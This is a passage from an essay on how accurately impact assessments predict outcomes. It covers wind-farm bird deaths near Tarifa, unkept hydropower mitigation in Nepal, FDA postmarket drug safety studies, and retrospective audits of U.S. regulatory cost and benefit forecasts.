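Spanish officials try to keep wind farms away from the places where they would be most dangerous to birds. Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues (2012), in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, tested how well this worked near Tarifa, on the Strait of Gibraltar, where huge numbers of birds migrate between Europe and Africa. Observers spent more than 7,000 hours counting the birds that flew over 53 proposed sites and noting how high they flew. Officials used these counts, along with nearby nests and the presence of endangered species, to sort the sites into three levels of risk. They approved 20 sites and refused 33.

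Once the wind farms were running, trained searchers looked for dead birds under every turbine every day. They found 596, including 138 griffon vultures. The average of 1.33 birds per turbine per year was among the highest rates reported. The researchers found that sites with more birds before construction did not have more deaths afterwards. The number of birds seen per hour explained 0.04% of the variation in deaths. For vultures alone it explained 14%, which just missed statistical significance.

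Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that officials had refused the sites that looked most dangerous, so the 20 that remained were fairly alike, which makes a correlation hard to find. They reply that vulture counts at the approved and refused sites overlapped a good deal, and that a method meant to admit only low-risk sites should not have admitted some of the deadliest on record. The small sample is another limitation. With 20 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

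I find the reply persuasive about the approved sites, where the counts evidently did not identify the dangerous ones. Nobody knows how many birds would have died at the other 33 sites, so the result doesn't show that officials were wrong to refuse them. The result is more credible because a co-author worked for the consultancy that had carried out the original bird studies, and so had little reason to want them to look bad.

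The assessments probably predicted bird deaths poorly because they covered whole sites, while deaths varied more between turbines within a wind farm than between wind farms. Soaring birds follow air currents shaped by the hills, so one turbine can be deadly while another in the same row kills none. The developers had not yet decided where each turbine would go. Everyone had identified bird deaths as a risk, but officials still learned little from thousands of hours of careful counting about where the deaths would happen.

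### Promises that nobody kept

An impact statement that relies on mitigation can also fail because the developer never carries out the mitigation. In *The pending promises of mitigation measures in Environmental Impact Assessments*, Paudel, Ghimire and Phelps (2025) studied hydropower in Nepal, which has approved more than 450 assessments of all kinds since 1997. They identified 26 mitigation measures common in hydropower assessments, then visited nine projects and interviewed field staff and residents. Developers had carried out little of what they had promised. The government had monitored only about 15% of approved projects, so most developers had little reason to expect anyone to check.

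Nine projects are too few to give a national rate, but other reporting from Nepal describes similar problems. According to Dialogue Earth's *A waste of time and money*, in 2022 the responsible government department had one person assigned to check promised measures for the whole country. Hydropower plants must release 10% of a river's water downstream all year. A former head of the environment ministry's assessment section helped study the plants on one river and found that they released none. The managing director of the state electricity authority said officials knew about this but could not force plants to comply, because the country needed the power.

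The reviewers who approved the assessments were also short of time and staff. In 2018 a consultant submitted an assessment for an airport at Nijgadh that would have required clearing 2.4 million trees. The assessment referred to the electricity the project would generate, because someone had copied a sentence from a report on a hydropower plant. The ministry approved it about two months later. Dialogue Earth quotes an official who said there had not been much time to review such a large technical document. In 2022 Nepal's supreme court told the government to start the assessment again.

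An auditor needs to check separately whether the developer took the promised measure and whether the measure worked. An auditor who compares one of the dry rivers with an assessment that predicted enough water for fish will probably record an inaccurate prediction. But the biologists may have correctly predicted what would happen if the plant released 10% of the water, in which case the river is dry because the plant's managers didn't release it.

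American agencies did better on the first of these. Culhane rated 35 forecasts about mitigation, and they were on average the most accurate group, with 22 of them close. At the metal mines, too, measures failed more often than they were missing. Mitigation was unidentified, inadequate or not installed at only 3 of the 25 mines, while 9 had leaks, collapses or spills.

Some research evaluates only the measures that assessments propose, which is easier than checking what happened afterward. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a study of Indian assessments, found that 85% of projects gave priority to reducing air pollution at its source. This figure describes what the reports propose, not whether the projects carried it out.

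### Why the results seem to clash

The audits of long lists of predictions and the audit of mines contradict each other less than they seem to, because the first give an error rate per prediction and the second gives one per project. Wood and colleagues could check about 17 predictions per project and judged nearly four of them inaccurate. At that rate, about 98% of projects would have at least one wrong prediction if the errors were independent, and somewhat fewer if they clustered.

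The audits of long lists also give a forecast about noise or archaeological sites the same weight as one about poisoned groundwater. In the same Environment Canada volume, Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel describe an extreme case from before environmental law existed. In 1853 the American government began surveying routes for a railroad to the Pacific. The reports compared the routes by gradient, snow depth, fuel and cost. They never mentioned that the railroad might bring the bison close to extinction, which an auditor who gave every item equal weight would count as a single omission.

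Vague forecasts widen the gap further. An auditor can check whether a mine exceeded a numerical water standard, but can hardly show that a forecast of "sufficient capacity" was wrong. Culhane's audit leaves 154 effects after excluding the 85 where the forecast was vague, the outcome was obvious, nothing was expected and nothing clearly happened, or it was too early to tell. He judged 69 of the 154, or 45%, close or arguably accurate. Only 15 were flatly wrong, but 45% is much less reassuring than a figure that counts every vague forecast as a success.

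### Why audits undercount unlisted effects

Impact assessment practitioners tend to think that unlisted effects are uncommon. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, summarizes the follow-up studies as finding that "it's rare for impacts not to be identified at all", though people often overestimate or underestimate them. The audits do report very few unlisted effects, but they would report few even if there were many.

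Like Canadian follow-up, these audits start from the listed predictions, so they find other effects mainly by luck. Culhane's teams tried to compensate by asking knowledgeable people what else had happened. This helped somewhat, but those people could report only effects they had noticed and connected with the project.

The audit teams were poorly placed to notice some kinds of effect. They found 89 sets of measurements taken over time, 42 of them economic and only 9 biological. An audit can't measure how many frogs a road has killed if nobody counted them before it was built. The one harmful unlisted effect in Culhane's audit, at Tacoma, came to light only because later studies happened to show that the harbour's sediments were toxic.

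In 18 cases, the auditors had data on an effect that the impact statement had forecast, but they could not tell whether the project had made a difference because the figures varied too much or continued an earlier trend too smoothly. The audit would have missed an effect of the same size that the statement had not forecast.

Audits can also easily miss late effects. Culhane preferred projects finished before 1979 so that he would have about five years of data afterwards, which is too short to find a harm that takes twenty years to appear. Wood and colleagues had to leave out some predictions because of their timing. Kuipers and colleagues were careful to say that the predictions for the clean mines had been right "thus far".

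The British audit reported six unlisted effects in 28 projects. The true total would be about 12 if people noticed and reported half of all unlisted effects to the auditor, and about 60, or more than two per project, if they noticed and reported a tenth. Both totals are consistent with the audit, because it doesn't estimate what share of unlisted effects was reported.

An auditor could roughly estimate how many effects the assessments failed to list by sending two teams to the same projects and comparing their findings. Suppose one team finds 6 unlisted effects and the other finds 5, and 2 of these are the same. The second team found 2 of the first team's 6, which suggests that it finds about a third of all unlisted effects. Since it found 5, the total is about 15. This method is standard for estimating animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same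 conspicuous effects, and it can't include effects that no team could detect.

A better way is to start measuring before the project begins. Culhane admired a study of the Columbia power station in Wisconsin, in which university scientists from several disciplines began work before the plant was complete and did their own monitoring to strict standards. Measuring many things around a site gives some chance of finding a change that nobody predicted. This costs far more than reading old files, though, and few developers would pay for it voluntarily. Ordinary monitoring tracks the effects listed in the predictions, and this narrow focus also limits adaptive management, the practice of adjusting a project after approval as results come in.

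Culhane found no egregious unlisted effect in any of the 29 projects, but even if the informants had missed nothing, 29 projects would be too few to rule out uncommon disasters. If 5% of all projects had such an effect, a random sample of 29 would include no such project about 23% of the time. If 10% had one, this would still happen about 5% of the time.

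## Safety problems found after drugs were approved

Auditors of dams and mines mostly check effects that somebody predicted. After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and companies can report any bad reaction to FDA, whether or not the label mentions it. The drug also reaches people unlike those in its trials, as Duke-Margolis (2019), a health policy centre at Duke University, points out, and some of them react differently. Lasser, Allen and colleagues, in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of bad reactions reach FDA's voluntary reporting system. Even so, a doctor can notice a harm that nobody listed, so drug safety records can reveal effects that an environmental audit would probably miss.

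### How often FDA acted after approving a drug

Nicholas Downing and colleagues published the best-known recent count in the medical journal JAMA in 2017. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* includes their abstract. They followed all 222 novel therapeutics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, including 183 conventional drugs and 39 biologics, which are made from living cells. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 (32%) had at least one postmarket safety event. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

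There were 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. If they had fallen at random across the 222 drugs, about 43% of the drugs would have had at least one. The actual share was lower because the events were clustered in fewer drugs, as one would expect if a few drugs are much riskier or much less well understood than the rest.

The three withdrawn drugs were Bextra for arthritis, Zelnorm for irritable bowel syndrome, and Raptiva for psoriasis, according to Drug Discovery & Development. Bextra and Zelnorm posed risks to the heart and blood vessels, and Raptiva made a rare and fatal brain infection more likely. So only 1.4% of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. The other safety events matter too, so this figure should not be taken as the real miss rate. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a study of how FDA uses boxed warnings, argues that withdrawals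 measure safety poorly because they are rare and depend on more than how dangerous the drug is. For example, a drug that sometimes destroys the liver may stay on sale if patients have no other treatment.

A high count of safety events can also mean that FDA is monitoring drugs closely, as Downing said in remarks that Pharmacy Times quoted. A regulator that ignored every report would record no events. But Downing added that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear.

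### How the definition of "serious" changes the rate

In *FDA Drug Review* (1990), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported a much higher figure for older drugs. Its staff compared the original and latest labels of 198 of the 209 new drugs that FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, word for word, looking for changes that reflected a reaction serious enough to hospitalize someone, prolong a hospital stay, disable or kill. They also counted eight drugs whose labels had not yet changed but for which FDA was already tracking reports of such reactions. FDA officials and a panel of outside experts reviewed the classification. In all, 102 of the 198 drugs (51.5%) had what GAO called a serious postapproval risk.

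Lasser and colleagues used a much narrower definition, counting only new boxed warnings and withdrawals for safety. They searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a directory of drug labels. Of the 548 drugs that FDA approved from 1975 through 1999, 45 had gained a boxed warning and 16 had been withdrawn. Five were in both groups, so the total was 56 drugs, or 10.2%. Many of the newer drugs had been on sale for only a few years, and the researchers estimated that the share would reach 20% over 25 years.

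These two studies cover some of the same drugs, so comparing them can show how much the definition matters. The Lasser study's tables list 23 drugs from 1976–1985 that had gained a boxed warning or left the market by 2000. That is about 11% of the 209 drugs GAO started with, although by then the drugs had been on sale about a decade longer than when GAO checked them. The comparison is rough because the studies did not include exactly the same kinds of product, but it suggests that most of the gap between 10% and 51.5% comes from what the researchers counted, and little from changes in the drugs.

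A newer study shows the same thing within a single set of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011–2020 that FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit. FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69.2%), and in most cases the action included an addition to the label's ordinary warnings and precautions. Only 6 drugs gained a boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons. Under the Lasser definition, at most 8 of the 52 (15%) would count.

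Of 522 drugs approved from 1996 to 2012, 180 (34%) had ever had a boxed warning, according to a research letter summarized in Medical Xpress' *Boxed warnings are common in novel therapeutics* (2014). That percentage doesn't measure how often reviewers missed a danger, because it includes warnings that were on the label from the first day, about dangers the reviewers had already seen.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues published the most recent large count, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, in February 2026. They used the same three kinds of event as Downing and followed the 560 novel therapeutics approved in 2001–2019 until the end of 2024. FDA had acted on 130 of them by then.

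| Study | Drugs approved | What counted | Share of drugs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 1976–1985 | Withdrawal, or any sign of a new or greater serious risk, mostly from label changes | 51.5% |
| Lasser and colleagues | 1975–1999 | Withdrawal or new boxed warning | 10.2% |
| Downing and colleagues | 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 32.0% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 2001–2019 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 23.2% |

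The last two rows both include drugs from the same decade. If the 2026 study counted the same 71 drugs from that decade as having an event, only 59 of the 338 newer drugs, or about 17%, had one. This could mean that FDA's reviews have improved. But the newer drugs had been on sale for only 5 to 14 years, and many treat rare diseases, where harms are hard to detect because few people take the drug.

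All of these studies miss some late events. GAO's staff assumed that most serious risks appear within three years of approval. In the Lasser study, half of the changes came within seven years. Lasser and other researchers later extended the count to 748 drugs, and The Hospitalist reported that half of the boxed warnings appeared after the drug had been on the market for 12 years. The typical problem seems to appear later when drugs are tracked for longer.

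However, the date of a label warning can be a poor guide to when anyone discovered the risk. The Lasser tables include six blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors that gained a boxed warning against use in pregnancy. The recorded delay before the warning ranges from 1.5 years for benazepril to 11.7 for captopril, but all six warnings first appeared in the 1993 edition of the directory. Regulators had recognized one danger and applied the warning to the whole class, so the delays differ only because the drugs had gone on sale at different times. Some other labels lagged behind what was known. Three heart drugs of another class all gained a warning about stopping treatment abruptly, but in different years (1983, 1985 and 1987).

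### New risks and upgraded ones

GAO's descriptions of the label changes include unlisted effects, misjudged effects and changes that reflect no error in the original review.

One unlisted effect involved lactulose, a laxative whose label gained a warning that hydrogen gas could build up in the bowel and explode if a doctor used electric cautery during a colonoscopy. A growth hormone left the market because batches might have carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that can take years or decades to appear. The antidepressant trazodone turned out to cause prolonged, painful erections, and a third of the men affected needed surgery.

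The label for tocainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, already warned of blood disorders. FDA moved the warning into a box and added that a quarter of the reported cases of one such disorder had been fatal. Reviewers had also known that the painkillers butorphanol and nalbuphine could suppress breathing, and the new labels described this as a greater concern. In all three cases, reviewers knew of the effect but misjudged it. The change for protirelin was smaller. Its label already warned of marked changes in blood pressure, and the new label put that warning in capital letters. GAO counted this as a serious postapproval risk too.

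GAO found that the serious risks discovered after approval were often worse forms of reactions the reviewers had already known about. Liver damage, for instance, ranges from small, reversible changes in blood tests to fatal hepatitis. A trial may show only the blood-test changes, with deaths appearing later, when many more people take the drug. GAO suggested that reviewers could ask for more data when they see the mild form. The new serious risks were few compared with the reactions already on the labels, but a large share of the approved drugs had at least one, a pattern also seen in the environmental audits.

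*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases approved between 1999 and 2018, also suggests that later safety problems often come from drugs that already worried reviewers. Drugs that had a boxed warning at approval later had serious safety events at about eight times the rate of drugs without one. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 19), and some of the difference may arise because doctors watch a drug more closely when they know it is dangerous.

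The summaries of Downing's study don't separate its 123 events into unlisted effects, misjudged effects and changes of emphasis. The 32% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often reviewers overlooked a harm completely. The rate of unlisted effects could be lower, because many of the events concern known risks, or higher, because some harms have not yet been discovered.

### What a trial is too small to show

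The US health department, which includes FDA, objected that GAO's study had counted risks no review could have identified, and that GAO's recommendation assumed FDA could anticipate the unknown. GAO replied that it had meant to measure the risks, not judge the reviewers. The department had a point, because reviewers can't identify a risk when the evidence for it isn't in the file.

Most of the main trials behind drug approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to KQED's report on research by Downing's colleague Joseph Ross and others. In the earlier example, the chance of seeing a harm that affects one user in 10,000 was 26% with 3,000 patients. With 1,000 patients, it is only about 9.5%.

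If the trial ends without a case, the harm may still be quite common and the 1,000 patients may have been lucky. The usual upper limit is the rate, *p*, at which a trial of *n* patients would end without a case only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 patients, the limit is about 1 user in 333, so a trial without a case is compatible with as many as 3,000 cases among a million users.

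| Patients who took the drug | Chance of seeing a harm that strikes 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | If no case appears, the harm could still strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 9.5% | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 45% | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 86% | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to the FDA's new default of asking for one main trial instead of two. If each trial has 1,000 patients on the drug, dropping one trial raises the upper limit from 1 in 667 to 1 in 333.

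The table overstates what trials can detect, because it assumes that anyone who sees a case will recognize it as a side effect. That is reasonable for a strange reaction, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person, but not for harms that also happen without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.3%. With 500 patients on the drug and 500 on a placebo, there would be on average 6.5 heart attacks in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group, which looks like chance. The researchers would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet among a million users, the drug would cause 3,000 extra heart attacks. The painkiller rofecoxib caused this kind of harm.

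A harm that takes a year to develop won't appear in a six-month trial, however many people enroll. We also learn little from a trial about the people it excluded. FDA approved cisapride for adults with acid reflux at night. Lasser and colleagues report that many pediatricians then gave it to babies with reflux, and that doctors reported 24 deaths among those babies. The reviewers would have had to foresee how doctors would use the drug, as well as how it would affect the patients it was intended for.

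### Risks that were visible before approval

The FDA approved some dangerous drugs despite evidence of their risks. Before it approved alosetron, a bowel drug, there had been reports that the drug could cut off blood to the colon. Before it approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin, the agency had reports of a disturbance in the heart's electrical rhythm and two possible deaths. Both drugs later left the market because of these reactions. The reviewers didn't need a larger trial to know about the dangers, though one might have given a better estimate of them.

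In other cases, a reviewer could have worked out the risk from similar drugs, so Merton would have called the failure to foresee it error rather than ignorance. Timolol eye drops contain a beta blocker, a type of drug that can constrict the airways and slow the heart when taken by mouth. Enough timolol gets from the eye into the blood to do the same, and patients died. FDA then added a warning against giving the drops to people with asthma.

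The failures of alosetron and grepafloxacin can't establish that their reviewers judged badly. Many drugs show a worrying sign in trials, and some of those signs turn out to be false alarms. To measure the reviewers' judgment, someone would have to collect all the drugs with similar signs at approval and see how many proved dangerous. Lasser and colleagues did not do this. They make the more modest argument that FDA should demand more evidence when a drug treats a minor condition or when safe alternatives exist, because patients then lose little by waiting.

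The agency's own experts may also disagree about a known danger. In 2006 GAO examined how FDA had handled four drugs already on the market, including Bextra and cisapride (sold as Propulsid). Separate offices for new drugs and drug safety shared the work, and in some cases staff disagreed about how serious the harm was and what response would be proportionate.

### Deadlines and other warning signs

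Downing and colleagues also checked whether facts known at the time of approval were associated with later safety events. After they adjusted for other factors, psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times as many events as the comparison group, and drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many as other drugs. Biologics had 1.9 times as many events as conventional drugs. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision also had 1.9 times as many, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.1. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others.

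The researchers urged caution in interpreting these findings, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics* (2017). For example, 60% of the psychiatric drugs in the study had a safety event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases, according to Fricker. But FDA sometimes puts one warning on a whole class, as it did in 2004 when it told the makers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. A few such decisions could raise the psychiatric figure substantially even if reviewers had not been careless with each drug. The results for biologics may not be reliable either, because Doernberg and colleagues looked at drugs approved after October 2013 and found that FDA acted sooner on conventional drugs than on biologics.

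The deadline result matters most here because an organization can change its deadlines. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or 6 months for priority drugs, though no law requires it to. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Reviewers about to miss a deadline may well approve a drug they would otherwise have studied further. Harvard researchers reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems. FDA disputed this with its own statistics, according to CTV News.

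Drugs approved close to the deadline tend to be the difficult ones. Reviewers can finish early when an application is straightforward, but when the evidence is ambiguous, they ask questions, wait for answers and run out of time. Difficult drugs would then have more problems later even if the deadline did no harm. Downing found that drugs with the fastest reviews had fewer events, and Doernberg and colleagues found that FDA acted sooner on drugs whose reviews had taken more than 400 days. Both results fit this explanation and are the opposite of what we would expect if haste were the main cause of safety problems.

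A better test would use deadlines unrelated to the drug. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at approvals at the end of the year, at the end of each month and in the days before national holidays. They found that 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with the roughly 8.5% expected if approvals were spread evenly. In the United States alone, the share was 15.07%, according to the American Economic Association, about twice the average for the other months. Drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, especially those that reviewers had hurried most.

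This is better evidence that haste causes harm, since a drug's chemistry is unrelated to the timing of Christmas. It still isn't proof, because reviewers choose which files to clear before the holiday and companies choose when to apply. The December drugs may therefore differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

GAO had already tested for a December effect and found none. Of the drugs GAO studied, FDA approved 23% in December, and GAO's figures imply that 46% of these later had a serious risk, compared with 53% of drugs approved in other months. But there were only 46 December drugs, and by a standard calculation their odds of a serious risk could have been anything from about 60% lower to 40% higher than those of the other drugs. GAO could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect. GAO also found that, among drugs approved in under four years, those with serious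 risks tended to have had shorter reviews, but the length of review had no statistically significant effect once GAO included all the drugs and allowed for other factors.

If the December results are right and rushed reviews do cause extra safety problems, some of those problems must have been visible in the material the reviewers had. Another month of review can't reveal a reaction that nobody in the trial had, but it could give reviewers time to notice that a mild liver abnormality looks like the start of something worse, or to ask the company for more data. The results therefore suggest that sample size does not account for all of the misses.

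Researchers have also compared drugs approved before and after 1992, when Congress let FDA charge companies fees and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 new boxed warnings and withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 before it. The difference is consistent with the view that faster review makes approved drugs somewhat less safe. But FDA may also have become more willing to use boxed warnings, or better at finding harms, and either would raise the later figure even if the reviews were just as good.

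## Predicted and actual effects of regulations

Few people check what a regulation actually cost, even though a regulatory impact analysis gives its main forecasts in dollars and so should be easier to check than a drug label or an environmental impact statement. This is partly because firms keep their costs confidential and partly because an agency that reopens an old forecast risks embarrassing itself. The researchers who have tried mostly report that agencies overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them. They report much less about effects that no agency forecast.

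### How accurate the cost forecasts were

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of what the rules actually cost. Most were American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3.

An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covered 25 rules and gives more detail. The researchers consulted more than 50 specialists to find cases. Several specialists were sure that good evidence existed for a particular rule, but nobody could locate it. The researchers called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

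| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure the rule would remove | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The abstract of this version reports six underestimates of total cost, but the table shows two, and six is the number of underestimates of cost per unit.

The two main federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. They overestimated total costs mainly because they overestimated how much pollution or exposure the rules would remove. When a rule removes less than the agency forecast, the total cost falls, but so does the benefit. In 1976 OSHA issued a rule to protect workers at coke ovens,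 which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. The industry spent far less than OSHA had forecast, mainly because it did not fully comply, so an audit of cost alone would make the result look better than it was.

A forecast of total cost can also be right by accident. Harrington and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that an agency expects to cost 100 plants $200,000 each, or $20 million. If the industry turns out to have 200 plants that each spend $100,000, the total is still $20 million, even though both estimates behind it were off by a factor of two. If each plant also initially polluted only half as much as the agency had thought, the rule removes a third less pollution than forecast.

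### Where the errors came from

Agencies often misjudged the baseline, meaning what would have happened without a rule. Analysts who estimated the cost of the 1990 limits on sulfur dioxide from power plants did not foresee that railroad deregulation and other changes would cut emissions by about two million tons anyway. OSHA greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect.

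Analysts also failed to foresee innovation. They expected scrubbers, which wash sulfur dioxide out of a power plant's exhaust, to remove 80–85% of the gas, but scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Some innovations were simple. In the early 1970s officials set a limit for a toxic chemical, hexachlorobenzene, expecting that at least 17,000 cattle would exceed it and have to be destroyed. Farmers took precautions, and only three had to be destroyed. But an agency can't assume that technology will improve. For its renewable fuel standard, EPA counted on large volumes of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, and producers never made that much.

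Governments' own construction projects, by contrast, tend to cost more than forecast. Officials sometimes understate the cost deliberately to get a project approved, but projects can also exceed their forecasts when the estimates are honest. Suppose three designs for a bridge would each cost $100 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. An official who always picks the design with the lowest estimate will on average approve a forecast of $85 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. Harrington and colleagues see no reason why it shouldn't affect regulations too, but regulated firms push those cost estimates up. They supply much of the data, and they complain when an agency underestimates their costs but have little reason to correct an overestimate.

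In a later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) were less sure that agencies overestimate costs. They examined 28 published studies of 13 major EPA rules. Eleven of the studies concerned the sulfur dioxide program alone, because power plants report unusually detailed data. The reviewers could compare forecast and actual total costs for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated two and was about right on the third. For cost per unit, EPA had probably overestimated four rules and underestimated at least two, at least for some of the firms affected. The reviewers declined to say whether EPA's estimates were generally too high or too low. EPA (2014) also called its own four case studies too few for broad conclusions.

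Their clearest finding was that firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways EPA had not expected. To meet a limit on paint fumes, car manufacturers mostly changed the paint, whereas EPA had expected most factories to install expensive equipment to treat the exhaust. In the sulfur dioxide program, plants traded emission permits with other companies less than EPA had expected and saved more of them for later. Even so, the program cost about $700–900 million a year at first, within EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. The journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023), again names wrong baselines and innovation as the most common sources of error.

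### Forecasts of benefits

Researchers have checked predicted benefits less often than predicted costs. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarized nine case studies that made 34 comparisons of predicted and actual outcomes for 24 regulations. Morgenstern found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The organizers had hoped to study every rule of a given type, but they couldn't get the data and chose proposals by competition instead. Researchers could therefore have picked the rules with the most interesting outcomes.

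In one of these studies, Randall Lutter examined an FDA rule that required egg farmers to control a type of salmonella that people catch almost entirely from eggs. He compared illness from that type with illness from other types of salmonella, which are common in poultry but not in eggs. If the rule worked, illness from the egg-borne type should have fallen relative to illness from the others. Lutter found no clear sign that it had, though his test could have missed a modest benefit.

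Under a rule for paper mills, releases of chloroform fell almost exactly as EPA had forecast, releases of benzene and similar compounds fell by about half as much as forecast, and there was no significant drop in fine dust. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, studied five of EPA's most expensive rules on toxic air pollution. They found important reductions in printing and in pulp and paper but, according to Morgenstern, little or none in oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture.

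If an agency overestimates costs and benefits by the same proportion, it may still make the right decision. Suppose it forecasts a cost of $100 million and benefits of $150 million, and both turn out 40% lower. The rule then costs $60 million and delivers $90 million in benefits, so it is still worth adopting. If only the benefits are 40% lower, the rule costs $10 million more than it delivers.

The largest error in Morgenstern's set was an underestimate of the cost of a renewable fuel rule. Refiners who don't blend enough renewable fuel into their gasoline must buy credits, and the price of the credits is an upper limit on how much the rule adds to fuel prices. At times in 2013 and 2014, that price was as much as 15 times EPA's estimate. Speculation probably explains part of the gap, but the average and median prices were also well above the estimate.

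### Why a high average ratio does not prove bias

People who believe that agencies exaggerate costs often divide each rule's predicted cost by its actual cost and average the ratios. The average is usually well above 1. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, showed that this would happen even if the forecasts were right on average.

In his example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the best forecast is 100. If the rule costs 50, the ratio of predicted to actual cost is 100/50, or 2. If it costs 150, the ratio is 100/150, or about 0.67. The two ratios average 1.33, which makes the best forecast look like an overestimate by a third. Dividing actual cost by predicted cost removes the apparent bias, because 50/100 and 150/100 average 1. The first ratio is misleading because it can rise without limit when a rule turns out very cheap but can't fall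 below zero when one turns out very expensive.

Counting overestimates has a similar flaw. If nine rules cost 80 each and a tenth costs 280, the average is 100. An agency that forecasts 100 for every rule is right on average but overestimates nine times out of ten. Simpson gives reasons to expect this pattern, in which a few rules cost far more than the rest. For example, a rule's total cost is the cost per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it is very high when both are high.

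Simpson therefore tried a different test on rules with comparable predicted and actual totals. He found only 18 such rules, most of them from other countries, and could use seven of the 28 rules in Harrington's study. He then fitted a straight line to the predicted and actual costs. He expected unbiased forecasts to give a line through zero with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and the line passed close enough to zero that he couldn't rule out that the forecasts were unbiased.

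With 18 rules, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias, and Simpson made no strong claim for it. Harrington and colleagues also have evidence of bias that doesn't depend on ratios. They identified specific practices that push estimates up, such as reporting the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one. Simpson's more useful finding was that individual forecasts could be far off. One rule cost nearly five times as much as predicted, and another cost about an eleventh as much. Such errors might cancel out across many rules, but that does little to help an official who is approving just one.

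### Effects outside the agency's categories

All these studies measure misjudged effects. The researchers start from the agency's forecast and look for an actual figure to compare with it. Harrington and colleagues thought it far more important to compare the same components in both figures than to decide whether to include indirect costs. This approach tests the forecast fairly but, like the environmental audits, it usually leaves out effects that nobody listed.

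Agencies can leave large costs out of their estimates. They routinely count what firms spend on buying and running equipment, but rarely what the government spends on monitoring and enforcement. They also leave out disrupted production, the time managers spend on compliance, and investments that firms abandon. In models of the whole economy, the long-run cost of regulation is 30–50% higher than the direct spending, though nobody has tested those models against real outcomes.

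Many analyses also don't put a dollar figure on benefits. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) describes a study by Robert Hahn and colleagues of 48 American analyses from 1996 to 1999. In that study, 90% of the analyses put a dollar figure on costs, 50% put one on benefits, and only 29% calculated the difference. Hahn gave every analysis equal weight, so these percentages may understate how well agencies analyze their biggest rules, which get larger budgets.

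Agencies knew about some of the effects they left out of their predictions, such as the cost of enforcement. In three of five hazardous waste rules that Art Fraas and Randall Lutter examined, EPA left out the cost of handling items such as old batteries and fluorescent lamps. EPA was unsure whether the rules would cover these items and had no data. The rules did cover them, and EPA later exempted them, saving an estimated $200 million.

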